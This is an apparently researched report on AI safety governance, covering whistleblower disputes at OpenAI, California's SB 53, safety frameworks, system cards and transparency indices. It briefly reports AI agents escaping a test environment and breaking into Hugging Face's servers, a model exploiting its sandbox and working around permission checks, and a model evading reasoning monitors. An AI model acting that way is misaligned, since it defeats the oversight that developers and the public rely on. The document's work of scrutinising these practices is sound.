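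Better protection can also produce more bad reports. *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), by Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider, describes a laboratory experiment in which participants took roles such as manager, employee and prosecutor. When employees could claim protection simply by stating a belief that something was wrong, they filed more truthful reports and more fraudulent ones. The fraudulent reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate. Requiring some factual support reduced the problem. SB 53's "reasonable cause" standard falls between requiring a stated belief and requiring factual support. Requiring proof would be too strict for AI, because the person who notices a dangerous result may be the first to see it and may not yet understand it.

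Evidence from company hotlines is more encouraging. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in a hotline provider's records that companies with markedly heavier use of their channels later had about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20 per cent less in settlements. Companies that handle problems well may also attract more reports, so hotline use may not explain all of the difference. Still, a lack of reports is not good evidence that an AI developer has few safety problems.

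### The 2024 dispute and company policies

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kelsey Piper reported these terms in *Vox*. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and believed he was giving up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

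Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents, with his signature on them, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them unless the promise not to disparage was mutual. While the agreements lasted, outsiders could not tell whether former staff were quiet because they had no complaints or because they feared losing their equity.

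In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements about risk and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies to tolerate public disclosure when other routes had failed. That summer, U.S. senators wrote to OpenAI to ask about its policies against retaliation, its reporting channels and who received the reports.

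Another case from that spring resembled the events of 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired, said in an interview that he had given the board a memo about protecting model secrets from spies. According to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*, human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. OpenAI accused him of leaking. He replied that he had removed sensitive material from a brainstorming document about safety before sending it to outside researchers for comment, and that this was normal at the company. OpenAI denied that his warnings had led to his dismissal.

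OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024. The policy offers a hotline that accepts anonymous reports, bans retaliation and confirms that employees may go to government agencies. The *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, from the advocacy group the Future of Life Institute, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. The other six were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI.

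Some AI developers have published parts of their rules for raising safety concerns. Anthropic's scaling policy covers how violations of the policy are reported. In the October 2024 version, the company also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns, and not to keep such clauses secret. Google and Meta have public codes of conduct that forbid retaliation, but these general codes do not specify who will investigate a safety researcher's concern about a disputed test result or how long the investigation will take.

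SB 53 requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights, but not to publish the internal reporting procedure. Publishing it would take little effort and would let job applicants and outside lawyers spot a bad clause before anyone signs it. OpenAI's history shows the limits of a published policy, since its next serious dispute after publishing one was about conduct that a hotline does not address.

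### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter in which 20 House Democrats, citing the *New York Times*, say two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is accurate, the employees raised their concern as they should have, but executives did not respond to it properly.

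OpenAI brought in the nonprofit evaluator METR to investigate the breach. On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at OpenAI; Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI has explained the firing of the safety team members only in general terms. It first accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside established procedures (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It later told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October, it announced that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

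According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, the *Journal* reported an allegation that the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, and *Bloomberg* reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI also reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages, which delete themselves after a set time, in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. People use disappearing messages to protect secrets as well as to hide things, so the setting alone proves little, but it makes it harder to establish what the chats contained.

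The researchers answered in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts of their own. They deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and deny leaking a story to *The Information* about a new model design that might be harder to monitor. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak reports that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood.
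- Balesni was working with people at several companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter maintains that he coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Wang reports that OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. The letter adds that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

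The two sides disagree most sharply about whether the rules were clear. Both could be partly right, since a general ban on sharing confidential material could have been clear while the instructions for working with METR were still unfinished. Dated copies of the policies, the terms of METR's access and the surviving messages would do much to settle the question.

Outsiders do not know what each researcher shared, whether it was confidential, whether a manager had approved it, or whether colleagues did similar things without losing their jobs. Wang's case seems to involve a different kind of conduct from the other two, and OpenAI has not explained why it announced all three together. The letter also mentions a rumour about a shared board-level memo. The researchers believe the rumour is mistaken, and OpenAI never raised it with them. The House Democrats asked 11 sets of questions, including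 what the three had shared and with whom, and set a deadline of 13 November.

Whistleblower law probably does not settle the dispute in the researchers' favour. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, quoted by Nolan, noted that California protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He added that the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. In their letter, the researchers make no claim under whistleblower law. They argue that OpenAI punished what had been ordinary working practice, and that colleagues are now afraid to do the same. That fear is plausible, but the evidence for it so far comes mainly from people with a stake in the dispute.

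### Keeping secrets and talking to evaluators

OpenAI has good reasons to control what information its employees share outside the company. A description of its infrastructure could help a foreign intelligence service or a criminal break in, and a new training method may be very valuable to a competitor. But a safety researcher also has good reason to talk to outsiders, because an evaluator who has tested several companies' models may recognise a problem that nobody at OpenAI has seen before.

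Protecting trade secrets conflicts most with raising safety concerns when the secret is the source of the risk. If a new architecture makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, its design is both a trade secret and what an evaluator most needs to know. Removing the sensitive details, as Balesni describes doing, works only if the concern still makes sense without them.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. A worried researcher can therefore show a lawyer the evidence before deciding what to do. The immunity does not cover disclosures about dangers that involve no suspected violation, or the everyday technical discussions in which researchers work out whether a danger exists.

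A company could list the outsiders each researcher may speak to and the subjects they may discuss. This would have been most useful to Korbak. A one-page agreement at the start of the METR investigation could have named METR's staff, the records they could see and the manager who would decide doubtful cases. A list would have suited Balesni's work less well, because negotiating among companies means talking to people nobody can name in advance. Because a company could remove an awkward evaluator from the list, removals should need approval from someone outside management, such as the board's safety committee.

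Written rules on content would cover more situations. A company might let staff discuss published methods freely, require a manager's approval to share unreleased test results, and forbid sharing model weights outside the company. Korbak and colleagues asked for rules like these so that employees would not have to guess what they were allowed to share. Approvals would need a deadline, because otherwise a manager could block a finding they dislike by never answering. The rules would also need an exception for legally protected reports, which companies cannot forbid under SB 53.

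If researchers and evaluators used an approved channel that kept their messages, an investigator could later check what they had shared, which would make disputes easier to resolve. But people are less candid when their employer can read everything. An outside custodian could hold the records and open them only after a formal complaint. This would protect the company's secrets without letting managers monitor every conversation.

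Legislators could also let employees report concerns to an independent auditor. Illinois will require large developers to give auditors unredacted versions of published documents and other materials they reasonably need, but the section of the AI act that protects safety staff does not list the auditor among the people they may report to. Adding auditors would be a modest change. They will already work under confidentiality rules, and their access will make them better able than most officials to judge whether a technical concern is justified. The change would also partly answer Bullock's objection, because it would extend protection to reports made to a vetted recipient with a legal duty to report its findings, not to any outside group an employee trusted.

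## What frameworks, system cards and transparency reports contain

An outsider who wants to check whether a developer kept its own rules needs the safety framework, which sets out the rules, and the system card or transparency report, which describes what the developer found when it applied them to a particular model. SB 53 requires both documents from large frontier developers but lets them decide most of the content.

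### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI. Most frameworks consist largely of conditional promises. The developer describes a dangerous ability, such as giving someone with basic scientific training significant help with a biological weapon, and lists the protections it will have in place once a model has that ability.

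Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. Using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. Setting thresholds for dangerous abilities and assessing whether a model has crossed them
3. Applying protections based on those assessments
4. Reviewing the assessments and protections before release or extensive internal use
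5. Using third parties to assess risks and protections
6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures
7. Securing unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. Making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
10. Managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

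The law prescribes which subjects a framework must cover but lets the company decide what to promise on each. Once a large developer publishes its framework, it must comply with it, which gives it a legal reason to avoid precise promises. For example, it is easier to show that a company has broken a promise to hold back any model that fails more than 0.5 per cent of weapons tests than a promise to "apply appropriate safeguards".

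Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law does not specify what counts as an adequate justification. It also does not require notice before the change, so a company could loosen a limit, release a model under the looser limit and publish the justification weeks later.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, while its Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law. California may not be able to enforce a promise in the scaling policy unless it also appears in the compliance framework.

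### Anthropic's change of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which was part of a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Version 3.0 of its scaling policy kept the existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. But it moved some stronger measures, including security good enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

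Anthropic explained that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. It added that the federal government had shown little interest in AI safety, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. GovAI reports a further reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive protections or a pause.

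Anthropic also cited competition. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The difficulty is real, but it was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth much. GovAI's reviewers were also negative at first but became more favourable. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they point out that the policy always had an escape clause. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second widened the exception to cover a competitor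 about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. The reviewers still fault Anthropic for not correcting people who thought the promise was binding, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new disclosures.

Those disclosures are the risk report and a public "roadmap" of safety goals. Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals and does not treat them as hard commitments. By April it had achieved two of them. One required it to launch ambitious research projects on security, but not to complete them, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals.

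The timing of the change also looks awkward. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it dropped that threshold and kept a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic may have dropped the lower threshold because it could no longer test for it reliably, or because a model was about to cross it. The dates on early drafts of the change could help an auditor work out which.

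On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its "ASL-3" security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It put the standard into effect for the first time later that month. Anthropic called the revision minor and recorded it in a public log, which let critics find it.

The higher threshold was in dispute by November. Anthropic decided in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected, citing METR's recent estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly up to three times. He wrote that Anthropic gathers a lot of data but ultimately makes its threshold decisions on "vibes", though he thought most of those decisions were good.

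Then, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported. Anthropic had dropped its earlier promise to pause, but version 3.1 of its policy made clear that it could still choose to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that control over a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic's current policy relies much more on willingness than its old one, which came closer to requiring a pause and let outsiders read beforehand what was supposed to trigger it.

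### From model cards to system cards

System cards grew out of model cards, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They suggested publishing a page or two with every trained model, listing its intended uses, the data used to test it and its results for different groups of people. One of their example cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, broke down error rates by age and gender so that a buyer could see which groups the program was likely to misread.

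General-purpose chatbots don't fit this format well, because they have too many uses to list and their safety depends on the filters, instructions and monitoring around the model as well as on the model itself. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 therefore covered safety training, usage policies and the findings of outside testers. Cards have since become much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has more than 200 pages.

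### One card against California's list

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must contain seven items, and large developers must include four more.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and blocks certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser restrictions.

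| SB 53 item | Who owes it | What Anthropic's card provides |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | Every frontier developer | Address on the title page |
| A way to contact the developer | Every frontier developer | Link to a support page |
| Release date | Every frontier developer | Card dated 1 September 2026, for publication alongside the release |
| Languages | Every frontier developer | Description of the model as multilingual, plus test results |
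| Types of output | Every frontier developer | Text only |
| Intended uses | Every frontier developer | General use for Fable, vetted access for Mythos |
| Restrictions on use | Every frontier developer | Link to the usage policy; account of what Fable blocks |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Large developers | Sections on weapons, misaligned behaviour and automated research |
| Results of those assessments | Large developers | Scores, and a judgment on each threshold |
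| Extent of third-party involvement | Large developers | Most tests in-house; outside testers named, including METR |
| Other steps under the framework | Large developers | Account of safeguards; link to the compliance framework |

A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million could cover its seven required items in half a page without mentioning any risks. The four items for large developers cover nearly everything a safety researcher would want, but the law requires only summaries.

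Anthropic goes beyond the list by reporting tests on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, child safety, political bias and elections, none of which falls under SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It also volunteers unflattering results. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox (a closed test environment) to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. The model was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

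Some of this is hard to interpret. The card's summary gives no probabilities for "very low" or "low", so a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk has doubled or grown tenfold. The summary also reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses during internal use. Readers need the total number of responses as well as this rate, because in 100 million responses it could mean almost 10,000 cases.

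### What makes a test result usable

In 2025, Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities. They wrote it for chemical and biological risks, but most of it would also suit other risks. Under the standard, developers should explain what a test measures, how they built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and people performed on it, and what they concluded.

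A test score is hard to interpret without a threat model, an account of how the ability being tested could lead to harm. Anthropic uses two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers a model that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 covers a model that could substitute for one of the few experts able to develop new ones. A virology quiz is relevant to CB-1 but is much weaker evidence about CB-2, because developing new weapons takes original ideas and good judgment over a long project.

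Anthropic's expert testers mostly used an earlier version of Claude without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. This was sensible, but it means their scores do not exactly describe the model that customers received. Anthropic considers the earlier version representative.

Testers also have to make a serious effort to draw out a model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation, because a low score after a weak effort is poor evidence that the model is safe. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its earlier tests lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Participants in its later human-run tests generally had web search, research tools and a model that could think at length before answering.

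Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 on the virology quiz is hard to judge without knowing that the experts who set the baseline averaged 0.221. But a baseline can also be too easy to beat. The opening summary in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mostly compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, but readers can't tell from this comparison whether Astra's number of flags is acceptable.

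Small differences between scores may be noise. On the virology quiz, two older Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, scored 0.59 and 0.56. After Anthropic updated the quiz software, they scored 0.55 and 0.59. Expert opinions varied far more. Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero for usefulness. An average would have hidden that disagreement, and there are too few ratings to tell who was right.

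Success rates are harder to interpret when an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI tested Astra against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of the time, up from 96.23 per cent, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold, to 0.21 per cent. But if each attempt had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of working, an attacker who made 330 attempts would have an even chance of at least one success. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent. For one set of jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to talk a model out of its refusals, OpenAI reports how well the model resists as the number of attempts grows, which is more informative.

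STREAM also asks what result would have changed the developer's conclusion, which is where many cards are weakest. Anthropic considered a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. These scores changed little, because the company was already treating its models as having CB-1 abilities. The CB-2 decision depended much more on judgment. In one planning exercise, graders could not reliably tell the work of general biologists using the model from that of specialists using it. Since CB-2 is about replacing rare experts, that looks like a step towards the threshold, but only five teams took part, and the specialists noticed technical problems that the model had missed. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was still too weak at generating new ideas and at strategic judgment to reach CB-2. When Mowshowitz reviewed the card for its successor, he agreed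 that the successor had not reached it either, but asked what higher number would have led Anthropic to decide that it had.

Two other STREAM questions would expose rushed decisions by having developers report how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether staff disagreed about them. If OpenAI had answered both for GPT-4o in 2024, readers would have learned about the one-week testing period from the company rather than from the *Washington Post*.

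A usable system card entry for the invented weapons test would give enough detail for a sceptic to know what to challenge. It might read: "Twenty contractors with biology degrees spent three weeks attacking the release version with its filters on. They succeeded in 12 of 1,000 attempts (1.2 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 2.1), compared with 31 of 1,000 for our previous model. This exceeds our limit of 0.5 per cent, so we postponed release. We have not tested attackers with more time or money."

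### Late, missing and overlong cards

Before SB 53, developers could publish a model card whenever they liked. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. The Google and xAI cards appeared after customers had chosen the products and journalists had reviewed them.

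SB 53 makes late reports illegal for the models it covers, but companies could still dispute whether a report is due. The rule does not apply when a developer gives outsiders a model mainly to help develop or evaluate it, and a company might try to describe a large public preview that way. Large developers also decide, in their own frameworks, when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A system card can also leave out a version of a model, as OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did with GPT-5.4 Pro.

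Long cards create the opposite problem, because readers skip parts of them. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a review by someone who reads the card for each new frontier model, glosses over whatever had not changed much. That is reasonable at such length, but it makes a new problem in a familiar section easy to overlook. NASA's engineers unintentionally hid their most important fact at the bottom of one slide, and such a fact is even easier to miss in 319 pages.

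A good summary helps readers of a system card. OpenAI opens the Astra card with a seven-point summary, which it also published separately as *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. The first point is the "Critical" rating for cyberattacks. The most troubling of the others is that Astra, when told to, could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning. This point comes fifth, after three more reassuring ones, but OpenAI gives it the most space and explains that the finding comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide.

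OpenAI also keeps a log of changes to the card. On 9 September, six days after publication, it added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in every setting. On 22 September, it corrected results from a medical test that it had set up wrongly. Such a log helps readers, but anyone who quoted the original card may never see the corrections.

Readers also need to know which version of the framework a card uses. Anthropic lists five versions of its scaling policy between February and July 2026. The May version revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, so "below CB-2" meant something slightly different in September than it would have in March. A page at the front of each card listing new risks, changed tests and changed thresholds would save regular readers a lot of time.

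### Redactions and false statements

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. In the invented case, the company could withhold the 12 successful prompts on grounds of public safety. It would struggle to justify withholding the 1.2 per cent failure rate, because the public would learn a great deal from it and few attackers would benefit.

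"Trade secrets" is the ground for redaction most open to abuse, because almost any detail of how a company trains or tests a model might help a competitor. The law does not appoint anyone to check redactions before publication. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025) points out that the EU instead requires disclosure directly to regulators. This can give regulators more information, though it may leave the public with less.

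No frontier developer may make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. If the invented company were a large developer and released its model anyway, a claim in the system card that the model had "met all release criteria" would probably break both rules. A statement based on an honest mistake, such as a wrongly configured test that the developer later corrects, would probably fall under the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

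New York and Illinois require much the same documents as California. The main differences are in enforcement, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). New York and Illinois can impose penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, while California's limit is $1 million. Illinois also bars covered developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. New York's act has no whistleblower protections of its own, which matters because people who worked on the tests are the most likely to recognise a false statement in a system card.

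Even $3 million is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer probably has more to fear from the publicity, or from customers and investors who relied on the false statement.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, has a voluntary system that reaches beyond American and European law. Its leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency, and in October of that year they agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, launched a questionnaire for companies to report how they apply the code, and it publishes their answers.

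The questionnaire's seven parts cover identifying risks, managing risks and securing information, reporting on AI systems, governing the organisation and handling incidents, labelling AI-generated content, investing in safety research, and advancing human and global interests. SB 53 does not require developers to report on labelling or research spending. The first reports appeared in April 2025, and an OECD analysis that September covered 20 organisations. These included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as several Japanese companies, such as NTT and Fujitsu, that publish less about safety in English.

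Companies answer the OECD questionnaire for the whole organisation, so a reader can learn that a developer uses outside testers but not what those testers found in its latest model. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD does not verify the answers. The questionnaire is most useful for comparing policies across countries and for finding claims to check elsewhere. For instance, if a company tells the OECD that outside experts test its models before release, its next system card should name those experts and report what they found.

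## Measuring what companies disclose

Comparing developers by hand is slow because a system card can exceed 300 pages and each company organizes its own differently. Researchers have built scorecards to make comparison easier. The Foundation Model Transparency Index counts what companies disclose, while the AI Safety Index uses a panel of experts to grade their safety practices. Other researchers check whether companies keep their promises, and since January 2026 California has been able to seek penalties from large developers that break some of them.

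### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

"Foundation model" is an academic term for a general-purpose model that other products build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the newest edition of the index, scores 13 companies on 100 questions, called indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, and 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release. The other 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Each indicator is worth one point, so disclosing water use raises a company's score as much as naming the outsiders who tested its model for dangers.

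The team asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven agreed, down from 14 the year before. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The team compiled reports itself for six companies it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, using websites, papers, model cards and regulatory filings. It also ran an AI agent over the same sources. For each company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators, and missed information they had found on an average of eight. Some of what it returned looked relevant but was not, so people still had to check everything.

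To earn the point for the 2025 indicator "capabilities taxonomy", a company must disclose a list of the specific abilities it aimed for in post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw model into a usable product. In 2023 and 2024, a company could earn the point with any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. A developer that said its model can write, translate and produce code would have met the earlier standard but not the 2025 one, because readers can't tell from that answer whether translation was a goal of the training or a side effect.

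Two researchers score the answer independently and discuss any disagreement until they settle on a score. The developer then has a week to respond to the result. If it then discloses that it trained the model mainly for coding and for using other software, its score changes from zero to one. Seven of the 13 companies got this point in the end.

The two scorers agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions. The companies' responses affected the results more than the scorers' disagreements did. After the companies responded, the average score rose by almost 10 points, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19.

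The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little to gain from a high one.

The individual indicators reveal more about risk communication than the totals do.

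| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| Measures against theft of the model | 8 |
| The thresholds at which it treats a risk as too high | 7 |
| The outside parties it hired to assess risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, by the time of release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
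| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between its training data and its test questions | 0 |

Nearly every company publishes capability results, which help sell the product. Risk results can lead to lawsuits, as Wan and colleagues point out, and only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published them on time. To find a mistake, a sceptic would need the disclosures near the bottom of the table. For example, if a model saw the test questions during training, its score may reflect memory more than ability, and no company gave readers enough information to rule that out.

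### Why the average fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The researchers changed the test for the 2025 edition. Of its 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were the same as before, so the lower score is not enough to show that companies became much more secretive.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index for the first time, with low scores. The nine companies returning from 2024 averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the drop. Anthropic and the French developer Mistral also stopped preparing their own reports, which tends to lower a company's score.

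Some of the decline happened because companies disclosed less. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model and how much carbon this had emitted, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. Stricter questions probably explain part of Meta's fall, but other companies faced the same questions and lost far fewer points (Amazon lost two).

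### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute assesses the quality of companies' practices more than how much they publish. It also campaigns on AI, and organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Its latest index, from July 2026, grades nine companies in six categories: how they assess risks, what harm their products already do, how good their safety frameworks are, whether they could control AI that threatened human survival, how they govern themselves and how openly they share information. The grades are based on public material and information from the companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. For the previous edition, a panel of academics and governance experts reviewed public material and survey answers from five of the eight companies covered (Fortune, 2025).

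No company scored above a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the top scores as 2.66 for Anthropic (C+), 2.28 for OpenAI (C) and 2.01 for Google DeepMind (C). On the usual American scale, where a C+ is 2.3 and a B- is 2.7, Anthropic just missed a B-, OpenAI just missed a C+, and Google DeepMind barely got its C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The risk assessment category shows how a panel's grades differ from the transparency index's scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first in that category because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. The transparency index gives OpenAI a point for naming its outside testers and would give the same point if they were few and badly chosen, whereas a panel can mark a company down for that. But a panel's grades depend on its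 members, and other experts might weigh a broad set of tests differently. eWeek also cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

### Checking companies against their promises

Researchers can judge a company against the commitments it has chosen to make. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering subjects such as outside testing and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues turned these commitments into a scoring guide and used it to grade the public conduct of the 16 companies that had signed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent.

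The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. They may still have kept the promise, because a company could have excellent security without disclosing it. Wan and colleagues later found that eight of their 13 companies did disclose such measures, some for the first time in response to the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the later disclosures suggest that some companies that scored zero had security measures they had not made public.

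Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anyone who checks commitments therefore has to keep the old versions. A researcher who scored these companies only against their current policies would miss the changes, and might even record an improvement, because a weaker promise is easier to keep.

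### Allegations under SB 53

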